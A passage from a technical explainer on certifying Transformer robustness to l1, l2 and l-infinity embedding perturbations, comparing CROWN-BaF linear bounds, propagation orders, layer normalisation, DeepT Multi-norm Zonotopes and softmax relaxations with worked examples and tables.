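|---|---|---|---|
| Range of q and of k | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.859 to 2.141 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Largest gap between plane and product | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Upper plane's coefficients on (x₁, x₂) | (4, 0.2) | (4, 0.283) | (4, 0.4) |
| Upper plane at (1, 1) | 4.01 | 4.02 | 4.04 |
| Dual norm of the coefficients | 4 | 4.010 | 4.4 |
| Upper bound from the plane | 4.41 | 4.421 | 4.48 |
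| Upper bound from multiplying ranges | 4.41 | 4.586 | 4.84 |
| True maximum | 4.41 | 4.41 | 4.41 |

In l2 and l-infinity, the plane gives a tighter bound than the ranges because it keeps the coefficients. Raising x₂ raises q but lowers k, and after substitution the two effects almost cancel. Multiplying the ranges assumes that q and k can reach their maximums at the same point. In l-infinity that means q = k = 2.2, which would require δ₁ = 0.2, twice what the ball allows.

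In l1, both methods happen to be exact. The map from (x₁, x₂) to (q, k) turns the l1 diamond into a square that fills the rectangle of ranges, so every pair in the rectangle can occur. The l2 disc remains a disc and misses the corners. The l-infinity square becomes a diamond that touches the rectangle's sides only at their midpoints.

With a different q and k, the bounds can be tightest for a different norm. Let q = x₁ + 1 and k = x₂ + 1, again at (1, 1) with ε = 0.1. Each depends on one coordinate, so both range from 1.9 to 2.1 in every norm, and multiplying their upper limits gives 4.41. This is exact for l-infinity, whose ball fills the rectangle. The true maximum is only about 4.288 in l2 and 4.203 in l1, because the two coordinates have to share the perturbation. The plane gives 4.293 in l2 and 4.22 in l1, so the l1 bound is now the loosest of the three relative to the true maximum.

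### What the box leaves out

Both examples show how a verifier loses information about the shape of an l1 or l2 ball. The planes must hold over the whole rectangle, including corners that no allowed perturbation reaches. Concretising the planes with the right dual norm afterwards recovers only some of the loss, because their constant terms already allow for those corners.

The loss can be far larger with many hidden values than in two dimensions. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *SDP-CROWN* that, for ReLU networks under l2 perturbations, the usual bounds can be up to √n times looser than necessary, where n is the number of values relaxed together.

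Suppose 256 values lie in an l2 ball of radius ε around zero, and the next layer adds up their ReLUs. The sum is at most 16ε, which it reaches when every value equals ε/16. A standard verifier computes that each value ranges from −ε to ε and bounds its ReLU by half the value plus ε/2. The 256 constants add up to 128ε. The dual norm correctly limits the linear part to 8ε, but the total is 136ε, or 8.5 times the true maximum.

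Chiu and colleagues keep the slopes of such lines and recompute the constant so that the bound only has to hold on the ball. Here the constant falls from 128ε to 8ε, and the bound becomes exactly 16ε. On a convolutional image classifier with about 65,000 neurons, they certified 63.5 per cent of images in l2, compared with 2.5 per cent for α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimises its slopes. Their formula covers ReLU but not the products in attention, so it does not tighten CROWN-BaF's planes. Their results do suggest that much of the looseness in l2 comes from the box rather than the network.

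### Softmax as a chain of simpler functions

Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. CROWN-BaF breaks this into operations that it can relax one at a time, then multiplies the resulting attention weights by the values.

| Operation | Ranges needed | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Query entry × key entry | Both entries | Two planes |
| Exponential of a score | The score | Chord above, tangent below |
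| Sum of the exponentials | None | Exact addition of linear bounds |
| Reciprocal of the sum | The sum | Chord above, tangent below |
| Exponential × reciprocal | Both factors | Two planes |
| Weight × value | Both factors | Two planes |

The dual norm determines every range in the middle column, so l1 and l2 verifiers with the same ε already differ at the first product of two varying factors.

The first product example shows how this affects the exponential. The lower plane gives minimum scores of 3.61 in l1, 3.608 in l2 and 3.60 in l-infinity. Together with the upper bounds of 4.41, 4.421 and 4.48, these set the endpoints of the chord that bounds the exponential from above. The chord is at most about 4.5 above the curve in l1, 4.7 in l2 and 5.6 in l-infinity, although the highest possible score is the same in all three norms.

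The verifier uses a tangent as the lower bound on the exponential. It later takes the reciprocal of the sum of exponentials, so its lower bound on that sum must stay above zero. The tangent at a point d reaches zero at d − 1, so d must be less than 1 above the bottom of the range. Shi and colleagues use the midpoint of the range where they can, and otherwise a point 0.99 above the bottom. For a score between 0 and 4, the tangent at the midpoint would be −7.4 at the lower end. The tangent at 0.99 is 0.03 there, where the exponential is 1, and 10.8 at the upper end, where the exponential is 54.6. Once score ranges are wider than about 2, the lower bound on the exponential becomes very weak, which makes the upper bound on the reciprocal very large.

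The reciprocal decreases as the sum grows, so the verifier substitutes the lower bound on the sum when computing an upper bound on the reciprocal, and vice versa. Shi and colleagues take the reciprocal first and then use the product planes, rather than bounding the quotient directly with a single pair of planes, because the corner argument fails for division. For example, when x and y both lie between 0.05 and 0.15, x/y + 5y is smallest at x = 0.05 and y = 0.1, in the middle of an edge. A plane that satisfies the bound at all four corners could therefore still cross the surface elsewhere.

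The drawback of this decomposition is that the verifier treats the numerator and the sum as if they could vary separately, although the sum contains the numerator. Suppose a sentence has two tokens whose scores each lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The weight on the first is at most 0.73, reached when its own score is 0.5 and the other is −0.5. But the planes also have to cover the case in which the first exponential is at its maximum of 1.65 and the sum is at its minimum of 1.21, which gives a quotient of 1.36, even though a weight cannot exceed 1. The linear functions for the numerator and the sum preserve some of the connection between them because both depend on the same embedding, but the planes are still built for a rectangle that includes this corner.

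Zhang and colleagues identify these neglected dependencies as the main weakness of CROWN-BaF and relax softmax as a single function instead. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) also replaces the softmax bounds, but uses existing bound-propagation methods for the products in attention.

After the step in the last row of the table, the verifier sums the weighted values over all positions. It then concatenates the heads' outputs and applies the output matrix, which introduces no further relaxation. Each entry of the layer's output, like each entry of its input, is now bounded below and above by linear functions of the perturbed embeddings.

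### Forward and backward propagation

In the steps so far, the verifier works forwards, storing bounds on each hidden value in terms of the input and using them to bound the next one. Backward propagation starts from the value to be bounded, writes it as a linear function of the layer below, replaces each term with its own linear bound, and continues down to the input.

Backward propagation is usually tighter because terms can cancel before the verifier relaxes them. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons both copy ReLU(x), and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero. A forward pass keeps only the bounds on each copy, x and 0.5x + 0.5. Its upper bound on the difference is (0.5x + 0.5) − x, which reaches 1 at x = −1, and by symmetry its range is −1 to 1. A backward pass reaches ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) before relaxing the ReLU, so it returns exactly zero. In general,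 as Shi and colleagues show, a forward pass multiplies the difference between the upper and lower coefficients by the absolute values of the weights, while a backward pass uses the signed weights.

A fully backward pass through attention takes a lot of computation. Every output position depends on every input position, so the verifier needs a matrix of coefficients for each pair of positions in each pair of sub-layers. For n positions and m sub-layers, the number of matrices grows as m²n². A forward pass needs only one matrix for each position in each sub-layer, or mn matrices, because it expresses every bound in terms of the perturbed words.

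CROWN-BaF propagates bounds forwards through self-attention and backwards through all other layers. Outside attention, positions don't interact, so a backward pass from position i involves no other position until it reaches the nearest attention layer below. The verifier then stops the pass and substitutes the stored forward bounds, which are already expressed in terms of the input. This reduces the count to the order of m²n, smaller than for the fully backward method by a factor of the sequence length. The estimate assumes that few words are perturbed. Each additional perturbed word widens the forward matrices, so the saving is smaller when a perturbation affects the whole sentence or every patch of an image.

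In 2020, Shi and colleagues compared the three orders by perturbing one word at a time. They had to shrink the hidden layers by 75 per cent to make the fully backward method practical, so the resulting radii are not comparable with those of their main models.

| Average certified radius (time in seconds) | Forward only | Backward only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, l1 | 2.173 (12.6) | 3.737 (141.4) | 3.729 (24.0) |
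| Yelp, l2 | 0.599 (12.4) | 0.947 (140.4) | 0.946 (26.0) |
| Yelp, l-infinity | 0.084 (12.6) | 0.136 (143.9) | 0.136 (26.4) |
| SST, l1 | 1.592 (13.7) | 1.961 (177.6) | 1.961 (26.5) |
| SST, l2 | 0.366 (12.6) | 0.439 (178.8) | 0.439 (24.3) |
| SST, l-infinity | 0.050 (14.6) | 0.061 (181.3) | 0.061 (24.3) |

The combination is five to seven times faster than the fully backward method, and its certified radii are at most about 0.2 per cent smaller. It takes roughly twice as long as the forward method but certifies radii 58 to 72 per cent larger on Yelp and 20 to 23 per cent larger on SST. The running times hardly depend on the norm, as expected, because the norm only changes how the verifier measures a coefficient vector. The gains from backward propagation are also similar across norms. These results suggest that the order of propagation and the choice of norm have largely independent effects,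 at least for small models.

In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), the paper behind auto_LiRPA, Xu, Shi and colleagues generalise forward and backward bound propagation to arbitrary networks. A full backward pass for every intermediate range takes a lot of computation, so their "Forward+Backward" method computes those ranges forwards and runs a single backward pass from the output. They tested it on a normally trained Transformer for SST with 82.0 per cent accuracy, replacing words with synonyms instead of moving embeddings within a norm ball. With up to six substitutions, the forward method certified 35.0 per cent of test sentences and the hybrid 38.7 per cent. The hybrid's intermediate ranges are no tighter than the forward method's, so the improvement comes from the final backward pass.

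### The cost of the division in layer normalisation

Standard layer normalisation adds another chain of relaxations to each layer: a square, a square root, a reciprocal and a product. Shi and colleagues derived linear bounds for each of these functions to measure how much the division loosens the final bounds. The table gives their 2020 averages for the one-layer Yelp model with one perturbed word, along with the distance to the nearest word that flips the label.

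| Layer normalisation | Measure | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Certified radius | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Standard | Nearest label-flipping word | 199.3 | 15.4 | 3.07 |
| Without the division | Certified radius | 1.809 | 0.483 | 0.043 |
| Without the division | Nearest label-flipping word | 13.9 | 1.005 | 0.155 |
| None | Certified radius | 1.684 | 0.447 | 0.040 |
| None | Nearest label-flipping word | 12.9 | 0.905 | 0.127 |

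Removing the division raises the certified radius about 80-fold in l1, 25-fold in l2 and 9-fold in l-infinity. These factors understate the improvement, because label-flipping words are 14 to 20 times farther away in the standard model, so the same radius covers much less of the distance to them. As a share of that distance, the l1 radius rises from about 0.01 per cent to 13 per cent. The model with no normalisation has similar radii to the one without the division, so the standard model's small radii come from the division rather than the subtraction of the mean.

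The standard model's l1 and l2 radii are almost equal, but without the division the l1 radius is nearly four times the l2 radius. The standard SST model's radii are also close, at 0.015 in l1 and 0.013 in l2. For a fixed linear bound, radii this close would mean that one or two coefficients dominate. Something similar may happen here, but the relaxations also change with the norm, and Shi and colleagues do not discuss it.

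The paper contains a misprint that affects anyone reimplementing the standard version. The lower line for a square is a tangent at some point d, and it has to stay non-negative so that the verifier can take a square root afterwards. For a range from l to u with l positive, this requires d to be at most 2l. The paper derives this condition correctly but then sets d to the larger of 2l and the midpoint of the range, when it should use the smaller. For a range of 1 to 5, the printed rule puts the tangent at 3, which gives a lower bound of −3 on the square of 1.

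The huge ranges that this chain produces are an artefact of the relaxation. Before the learned rescaling, no output of standard layer normalisation can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value, where d is now the number of entries. The normalised entries sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d. If one entry is a, the others sum to −a, so their squares sum to at least a²/(d − 1), and a² can be at most d − 1. For 256 entries, the limit is just under 16. A verifier can soundly clip its ranges to this limit. But the limit is a constant, so where it replaces a linear bound, the coefficients on the input are all zero, and so is their dual norm.

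## Keeping l1 and l2 structure with Multi-norm Zonotopes

CROWN-BaF stores a lower and an upper linear function for every hidden value, but doesn't track how the relaxation errors in different values are related. Bonaert and colleagues built a verifier called DeepT that represents all the hidden values together as one set, the Multi-norm Zonotope. It extends the older Zonotope representation to l1 and l2 perturbations.

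### Two groups of noise symbols

A Zonotope is a centre plus a linear combination of noise symbols, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. It can represent an l-infinity ball exactly, with one symbol for each coordinate, but not an l2 ball, because a Zonotope has flat faces and the l2 ball is curved. The l1 ball in two dimensions is a Zonotope, since it is a square turned by 45 degrees. In three dimensions the l1 ball is not a Zonotope, because every face of a Zonotope is symmetric about its own centre and the ball's triangular faces are not.

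A Multi-norm Zonotope has two groups of symbols. Write φ for the group that shares one lp limit and η for the group with separate limits (ε remains the perturbation radius). The vector of hidden values is then:

x = c + Aφ + Bη, where ‖φ‖ₚ ≤ 1 and every ηⱼ lies between −1 and 1

Here c is the centre, and A and B are matrices of coefficients with one row for each hidden value. When one word is perturbed, the verifier starts with that word's embedding as c, ε times the identity matrix as A, and no η symbols, which gives exactly the lp ball. If p is infinity, both groups of symbols have the same constraint and the set is an ordinary Zonotope.

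With aᵢ and bᵢ for the i-th rows of A and B, the range of one hidden value is:

cᵢ ± (‖aᵢ‖q + ‖bᵢ‖₁)

The lq term is the dual of the lp norm that bounds φ, and the l1 term is the dual of the l-infinity norm that bounds η. The formula gives the exact range over the set because φ and η vary independently, so both can take their worst values at once. For example, if aᵢ = (3, −4) and bᵢ = (1, 2), the value can move in either direction by up to 4 + 3 = 7 for l1 perturbations, 5 + 3 = 8 for l2 and 7 + 3 = 10 for l-infinity.

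A single φ group can represent one perturbed word or a joint ball over several words. If each word has its own ball, each needs its own φ group, and the range then contains a sum of dual norms, as it does for linear bounds.

### Linear layers and relaxations

A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias d turns the set into (Wc + d) + WAφ + WBη, which changes the centre and coefficients but keeps the same symbols. Bonaert and colleagues apply sums, subtractions and scalings directly to the Zonotope without any error. The Zonotope therefore loses no precision in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, in the addition of a block's input to its output, or in layer normalisation without its division.

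Nonlinear functions add new noise symbols. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 3, the output lies between the parallel lines 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75. The verifier writes the output as 0.75x + 0.375 + 0.375η′, where η′ is a new noise symbol for the unknown position between the lines. The verification library boundlab, which borrows several relaxations from DeepT, handles every activation function this way. It computes the range of the input, multiplies the input by a slope, adds a constant and adds a new noise symbol scaled to the largest error.

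The two lines must be parallel because the set has only one coefficient for each hidden value and symbol. CROWN-BaF can use different slopes above and below, so its lines can meet at an input of 3, where the ReLU is exactly 3. The Zonotope still allows any output from 2.25 to 3 there. The same function also has several reasonable enclosures, none of them best in every case. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls designing them "an art" and says it is hard to predict which will do well in practice.

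In exchange, errors can cancel. If x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) becomes 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25η₁. When the network uses this value twice and subtracts one use from the other, η₁ cancels and the result is exactly zero. The forward linear bounds in the previous section gave −1 to 1 for the same subtraction. If two neurons compute the same ReLU and the verifier relaxes each one separately, their symbols differ, and the difference 0.25η₁ − 0.25η₂ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. A backward pass also gives −0.5 to 0.5 at best, because it has to use the upper line for one neuron and the lower line for the other. In both cases the Zonotope is at least as tight as a backward pass, although it needs only a forward pass.

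### How the l1 or l2 structure fades

Each new symbol is bounded separately between −1 and 1, whatever the norm of the original ball. The relaxation errors therefore form a box, and their contribution to a later sum grows as it would under an l-infinity perturbation.

The sum of 256 ReLUs from the previous section shows this. The inputs lie in a ball of radius ε around zero, so each ranges from −ε to ε in all three norms. Each ReLU becomes half its input plus ε/4 plus (ε/4) times a new symbol. The sum therefore has a centre of 64ε, and its 256 new symbols together contribute another 64ε.

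| Ball | Centre | Contribution of φ | Contribution of η | Upper bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 64ε | 0.5ε | 64ε | 128.5ε | ε |
| l2 | 64ε | 8ε | 64ε | 136ε | 16ε |
| l-infinity | 64ε | 128ε | 64ε | 256ε | 256ε |

The norm changes only the φ column. The bound is exact for l-infinity, 8.5 times too large for l2 and 128.5 times too large for l1. Standard linear bounds also give 136ε for l2, so keeping φ in a separate group does not remove the looseness that Chiu and colleagues address for ReLU networks. To remove it, a verifier would need to prove that the 256 errors cannot all be large at once.

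This example is unfavourable because each ReLU receives only one perturbed coordinate. In a trained network, a hidden value usually mixes many coordinates. If it has 256 coefficients of 1/16, it moves by at most ε/16 under l1, ε under l2 and 16ε under l-infinity. Its ReLU error is therefore smallest under l1, or absent if the range no longer crosses zero. So the norm still affects the size of the new coefficients, even though the new symbols range over a box.

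### The dot product

The query and the key in an attention score may both depend on φ and η. Write the query as q₀ + A₁φ + B₁η and the key as k₀ + A₂φ + B₂η. Multiplying out gives a constant q₀·k₀, terms that are linear in φ or η, and three quadratic terms:

φᵀPφ + φᵀMη + ηᵀSη

P = A₁ᵀA₂, M = A₁ᵀB₂ + A₂ᵀB₁, S = B₁ᵀB₂

The constant and linear terms fit the form of a Multi-norm Zonotope without relaxation. The quadratic terms do not, so the verifier bounds the absolute value of their sum by a number t and replaces them with t times a new symbol.

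Applying the dual norm twice gives such a number. The term φᵀPφ equals the sum of φᵢ(Pᵢ·φ) over all rows Pᵢ of P. By the dual norm formula, each Pᵢ·φ lies within ±‖Pᵢ‖q. The sum can then be treated as a linear function of φ whose coefficients are at most ‖Pᵢ‖q in absolute value, so applying the formula again bounds it by the lq norm of all the entries of P, read as one vector. The same argument bounds ηᵀSη by the sum of the absolute entries of S.

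This argument treats the two occurrences of φ as if they could differ. If P is the 256-by-256 identity and p is 2, φᵀPφ is the squared length of φ and lies between 0 and 1, but the bound is ±16. For l2, the largest singular value of P, which is 1 in this example, would give a tighter bound, but computing it for every pair of positions takes more work.

The two-dimensional product from the previous section allows a direct comparison between Multi-norm Zonotopes and CROWN-BaF's planes. The query entry is 2 + 0.1(φ₁ + φ₂) and the key entry is 2 + 0.1(φ₁ − φ₂). Their product has the linear part 4 + 0.4φ₁, and the dual norm bounds the quadratic part by 0.01 for l1, 0.02 for l2 and 0.04 for l-infinity.

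| Range of the product | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-BaF's planes | 3.61 to 4.41 | 3.608 to 4.421 | 3.60 to 4.48 |
| Multi-norm Zonotope | 3.59 to 4.41 | 3.58 to 4.42 | 3.56 to 4.44 |
| True range | 3.61 to 4.41 | 3.61 to 4.41 | 3.60 to 4.41 |

The Zonotope has a better upper bound than CROWN-BaF in l-infinity but a worse lower bound in every norm. Its two bounding planes are parallel and centred on the linear part, while each of CROWN-BaF's planes touches the product along two edges of the rectangle of ranges. Huang and colleagues show that for a single product, the centred planes leave the same mean gap as the CROWN-BaF planes of Shi and colleagues. The largest gap is half as big with the centred planes, but each of them touches the product at only two corners.

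### Why the order of the dual norms matters

Whether the verifier starts with the rows or the columns makes no difference for φᵀPφ and ηᵀSη, but it can make a large difference for the mixed term φᵀMη, because φ and η have different dual norms. The explanation below is derived from the definition of the set, not from measurements on DeepT.

Let the rows of M correspond to the φ symbols and its columns to the η symbols. Suppose the verifier bounds η first. It writes the term as the sum of φᵢ(Mᵢ·η) over the rows. Each Mᵢ·η is at most the sum of the absolute entries in row i, which gives one number per row. The dual norm for φ then turns these numbers into a bound:

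η first: the lq norm of the vector of row sums of |M|

If the verifier bounds φ first, it groups the term by columns. The contribution of column j is ηⱼ times a linear function of φ, whose largest value is the lq norm of that column. Each ηⱼ can be 1 or −1 independently of the others, so these values simply add up:

φ first: the sum of the lq norms of the columns of M

Bounding η first never gives a larger number, because the vector of row sums is the sum of the columns of |M|. By the triangle inequality, the norm of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their norms.

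| Matrix M | Order | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-by-n identity | η first | 1 | √n | n |
| n-by-n identity | φ first | n | n | n |
| Diagonal with entries 3 and 4 | η first | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Diagonal with entries 3 and 4 | φ first | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The identity matrix arises when the i-th entry of the query depends only on φᵢ and the i-th entry of the key only on ηᵢ. The mixed term is then the sum of φᵢηᵢ. Since every ηᵢ can match the sign of φᵢ, the maximum of this sum is the largest l1 norm of φ, which is 1 on the l1 ball, √n on the l2 ball and n on the l-infinity ball. Bounding η first gives this maximum exactly. Bounding φ first replaces the ball with a box, because it lets each φᵢ reach 1 separately.

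When φ is bounded in l1, bounding η first is exact for every matrix M. The largest value of φᵀMη over η is a convex function of φ, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the l1 ball, where one φᵢ is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. The value there is the sum of absolute entries in row i, and the largest such sum equals the bound. When φ is bounded in l2, the bound can be loose because of the signs in M. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), bounding either η or φ first gives about 2.83, while the true maximum is 2.

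In l-infinity, the two orders always give the same bound because both sum the absolute values of all the entries of M, so testing only l-infinity would not reveal a difference. With n symbols in φ, the φ-first bound can be up to √n times larger than the η-first bound in l2 and up to n times larger in l1. For one perturbed word with a 256-dimensional embedding, these limits are 16 and 256, respectively.

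The orders also agree for a single product of two numbers when only one of them carries relaxation errors. M is then a column times a row, so its columns are all multiples of one vector and the triangle inequality does not loosen the bound. If both numbers carry errors, the orders can differ. For example, the mixed terms of (φ₁ + η₂)(φ₂ + η₁) are φ₁η₁ + φ₂η₂, so M is the 2-by-2 identity. The orders can also differ when a dot product adds several products that depend on different φ symbols. With one perturbed word, the scores in the first attention layer contain no mixed term, since the model has not yet applied any nonlinear function. The mixed term first appears when attention weights, which carry relaxation errors from the softmax, multiply values that depend on φ.

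These factors apply only to the mixed term, not to the certified radius. The linear terms and the other quadratic terms are the same in either order, and the mixed term may be small by comparison. If the relaxation errors in the key come from earlier products, they shrink with ε², so the mixed term shrinks with ε³ and may hardly matter at small radii. ReLU errors can shrink only in proportion to ε, so the order can matter more when they are present. The effect on a trained model depends on how dense M is and how much of the final error comes from mixed terms.

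### Fast and precise bounds on the quadratic terms

To use the formulas above, the verifier must first compute M and S, which takes much more work than the rest of the dot product. Suppose each attention head has 64 query entries, φ has 256 symbols and η has 10,000. For a single query-key pair, each of the two products that make up M takes about 164 million multiplications, and S takes 6.4 billion. A sentence of 32 tokens has 1,024 such pairs per head.

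A verifier can avoid both matrices by applying the dual norm to the query and key separately. In the part of the mixed term with φ in the query and η in the key, the η part of key entry m is at most sₘ, the l1 norm of its row in B₂. The verifier multiplies the absolute values of the coefficients in the matching row of A₁ by sₘ, adds the 64 scaled rows and takes the lq norm of the total. This still bounds η first, but needs only about 650,000 multiplications and additions. The resulting bound is looser than the one from M because the verifier discards the signs before adding the 64 products, so positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel.

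Bounding φ first, without computing M, is looser still. This method multiplies the half-width of each query entry by the half-width of the matching key entry and sums the products. The matrix-multiplication rule in boundlab bounds the quadratic remainder this way. The rule is sound and needs only ranges, but in l1 and l2 it bounds each entry as if the full perturbation were available to that entry separately.

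More precise bounds are possible for ηᵀSη, where ordinary algebra removes some of the error:

- The square of a symbol lies between 0 and 1, not between −1 and 1. A term 2η₁² therefore lies between 0 and 2, and the verifier can write it as 1 plus a new symbol. Treating the two factors as independent would give a range of −2 to 2.
- The terms η₁η₂ and η₂η₁ are equal, so the verifier should add their coefficients before taking the absolute value. If S has entries 1 and −1 in these two places, their true total is zero, while the sum of absolute entries is 2.

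Both improvements require entries of S, whose number grows with the square of the number of η symbols. The project's code repository, *DeepT*, includes a version called DeepT-Fast. Experiments that use only DeepT-Fast and CROWN-BaF need a graphics card with at least 11 GB of memory, and reproducing all the experiments needs at least 24 GB.

### Softmax without a product

CROWN-BaF computes an attention weight by multiplying an exponential by the reciprocal of a sum that contains the same exponential. According to the documentation of boundlab, DeepT rewrites the weight so that this product disappears. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(xᵢ) gives:

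weightᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The verifier now needs only subtraction, exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal. Subtraction is exact, so any noise symbol that affects two scores equally cancels before the exponential. The term with j = i is exp(0), which is exactly 1.

In the earlier example of two tokens with scores between −0.5 and 0.5, multiplying the separate ranges allowed a weight of 1.36. With the new form, the difference between the scores lies between −1 and 1, so the true limits of the weight are 1/(1 + e) and 1/(1 + 1/e), or 0.27 and 0.73. A Zonotope gives slightly looser bounds because it still has to relax the exponential and the reciprocal with parallel lines.

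boundlab uses minimal-area relaxations for the exponential and tanh, and credits both to DeepT. For the exponential on a range from −1 to 1, the narrowest pair of parallel bounding lines has slope 1.18 and a vertical gap of 0.56. The lower line falls to −0.19 at the left end, although an exponential is always positive. The sum could then be as low as 0.81 and the weight as high as 1.23. If the verifier uses the tangent at zero as the lower line instead, that line reaches zero at −1. The gap widens to 0.72, but the sum is at least 1 and the weight at most 1.

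The reciprocal has a similar problem when the top of the sum's range is more than four times the bottom, because the lower of the two narrowest parallel lines then becomes negative at the top. The library constrains its relaxation so that the output stays positive. In the two-token example with the tangent at zero, the sum ranges from 1 to 3.72, so the ratio is just under four, and the final weight ranges from 0.04 to 1. This improves on an upper limit of 1.36, but the range is still more than twice as wide as the true one.

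With 32 tokens, the rewritten form needs 992 exponentials per query instead of 32, because each attention weight has its own set of differences. The error in each exponential introduces a new symbol. Since each exponential appears in only one sum, the verifier can add up the coefficients of the new symbols within that sum and use a single symbol instead, without losing precision. It can also merge in the reciprocal's error, which leaves one new symbol per attention weight.

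The new form does not ensure that the enclosed weights sum to one. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that every true softmax output sums to one, so any part of the enclosing set that doesn't is over-approximation. That paper also measures how much precision softmax relaxations lose. It starts from three scores of 1.5, 0 and −1 and lets each vary by up to r. The first score stays the largest until 1.5 − r equals r, so the true radius is 0.75.

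Linear relaxations like those of Shi et al. and Bonaert et al. certify a radius between 0.576 and 0.614, or 77 to 82 per cent of the true radius. Interval arithmetic certifies 0.456, or 61 per cent. Using the exact range of each weight separately would certify about 0.69. The remaining loss would come from letting the first weight reach its minimum at one score and the second its maximum at another.

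The test uses an l-infinity box on the scores, so it does not measure what an l1 or l2 group adds. A real classifier could also avoid the loss by comparing the final scores instead of their softmax. This is not possible inside attention, because the next operation uses the weights themselves.

### Limiting the number of symbols

A Multi-norm Zonotope gains symbols as it passes through the network. A layer with 32 tokens, four heads, 256 entries per token and 512 ReLUs per token can add as many as 32,768 symbols if every operation needs a relaxation: 4,096 for the attention scores, 4,096 for the weights, 8,192 for the products of weights and values, and 16,384 for the ReLUs.

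The layer's output has 8,192 values, so the coefficients for these new symbols take about 1.1 GB at four bytes each. The matrix takes about 3.2 GB after three such layers and about 13 GB after twelve, excluding working memory. CROWN-BaF's forward bounds on the same output take about 17 MB when one word is perturbed, because they depend only on that word's 256 embedding entries.

The usual remedy in Zonotope verification is to replace many symbols with a simpler box. The verifier chooses some columns of B to remove. For each hidden value, it adds up the absolute coefficients in those columns and uses the total as the coefficient of one new symbol that affects only that value. The range of every individual value stays the same, but the replacement loses the information that two values shared an error.

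Suppose one hidden value is 3η₁ + 0.1η₂ and another is 3η₁ − 0.1η₂. Their difference is 0.2η₂, which ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, and their sum is 6η₁. Replacing η₂ does not change the range of the difference and widens the range of the sum only from ±6 to ±6.2. Replacing η₁ lets the two large errors have opposite signs, so the range of the difference grows to ±6.2. A sensible rule is therefore to keep the columns with the largest coefficients and replace the small ones.

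In this layer, each reduction can add as many as 8,192 new symbols, one per value, so it helps only when the verifier removes many more than that. If the verifier reduces only one of the two copies after a residual connection has copied the input, their errors no longer cancel when the network adds them back together. Reducing the set before the copy is made avoids this.

The reduction should exclude the φ symbols, because their number does not grow with depth and replacing them would turn the l1 or l2 ball into a box. Replacing every symbol after every operation would give interval bound propagation.

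### DeepT against CROWN-BaF

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT certifies average radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. The code in *DeepT* uses CROWN-BaF as its baseline and runs on the SST and Yelp data. One of its introductory examples certifies a six-layer Transformer against l2 changes to the embeddings. This Transformer has twice as many layers as the deepest main models Shi and colleagues tested.

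Huang and colleagues judge DeepT less favourably. They consider it notably more efficient than the backward propagation of Shi and colleagues, but no better in verification results, so they used Shi and colleagues' bounds as the baseline for their own work on attention products.

The two assessments may refer to different verifiers, because CROWN-BaF replaces part of the fully backward method with forward steps. On Shi and colleagues' small models, the two methods certified almost the same radii, so the difference between them would not explain a 28-fold gap there. In deeper models, more forward steps precede the final bound, and a forward pass with separate lower and upper lines loses the cancellations that a Zonotope keeps. A large advantage for DeepT is therefore most plausible in deep networks, where CROWN-BaF's radii are so small that even a modest absolute gain produces a large ratio.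 A factor of 28 is not a reliable guide to the gain on a one-layer model, nor is it evidence of a gain specific to l1 and l2.

A Zonotope verifier is efficient because it goes through the network once and computes every intermediate range directly from the current coefficients. Its work per layer stays roughly constant with depth, as long as it limits the number of symbols. A fully backward verifier instead starts a new pass towards the input for each set of ranges, and these passes get longer with depth.

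DeepT also handles a second threat model, synonym substitution, which needs no lp ball. A Zonotope can enclose the embeddings of a word and all its synonyms in a box, with separate symbols for each word, so one pass covers every combination of substitutions. If 12 words in a sentence have four options each, there are about 17 million combinations. The box also contains many vectors that match no synonym, so the verifier may fail to certify a sentence that is safe. Even so, Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on the long sentences they tested.

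## Choosing a tighter relaxation of attention

CROWN-BaF bounds every product and every step of softmax with fixed formulas that depend only on the ranges of the inputs. Most later methods keep this scheme and replace one part. A verifier can tighten the bounds on the products, the bounds on the softmax, or the input ranges for either, and these options differ in how much of the l1 or l2 ball they retain.

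### Tilting the planes around a product

For a product qk, CROWN-BaF uses the upper plane k₊q + q₋k − q₋k₊, although k₋q + q₊k − q₊k₋ is equally tight on average. Any weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also valid. A verifier can therefore weight the second plane by α and the first by 1 − α, choosing a different α between 0 and 1 for each product. The same works for the lower planes.

Changing α tilts the plane without changing its height at the centre of the rectangle of ranges. The tilt changes the plane's coefficients on the input, and therefore the dual norm of those coefficients. The table shows this for the two products used earlier to illustrate CROWN-BaF's planes, with input (1, 1) and ε = 0.1.

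| Upper bound on the product | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = x₁ + x₂, k = x₁ − x₂ + 2: α = 0 | 4.41 | 4.421 | 4.48 |
| α = 0.5 | 4.41 | 4.420 | 4.44 |
| True maximum | 4.41 | 4.41 | 4.41 |
| q = x₁ + 1, k = x₂ + 1: α = 0 | 4.22 | 4.293 | 4.41 |
| α = 0.5 | 4.21 | 4.293 | 4.41 |
| True maximum | 4.203 | 4.288 | 4.41 |

In the first product, the tilt removes the plane's small coefficient on x₂. This helps in l-infinity, where the dual norm adds up all the coefficients, but not in l1, where only the largest one counts. In the second product, the tilt changes the coefficients from (2.1, 1.9) to (2, 2). This lowers the largest coefficient but leaves the sum unchanged, so only l1 benefits noticeably. The best α therefore depends on the norm, and no norm always gains the most.

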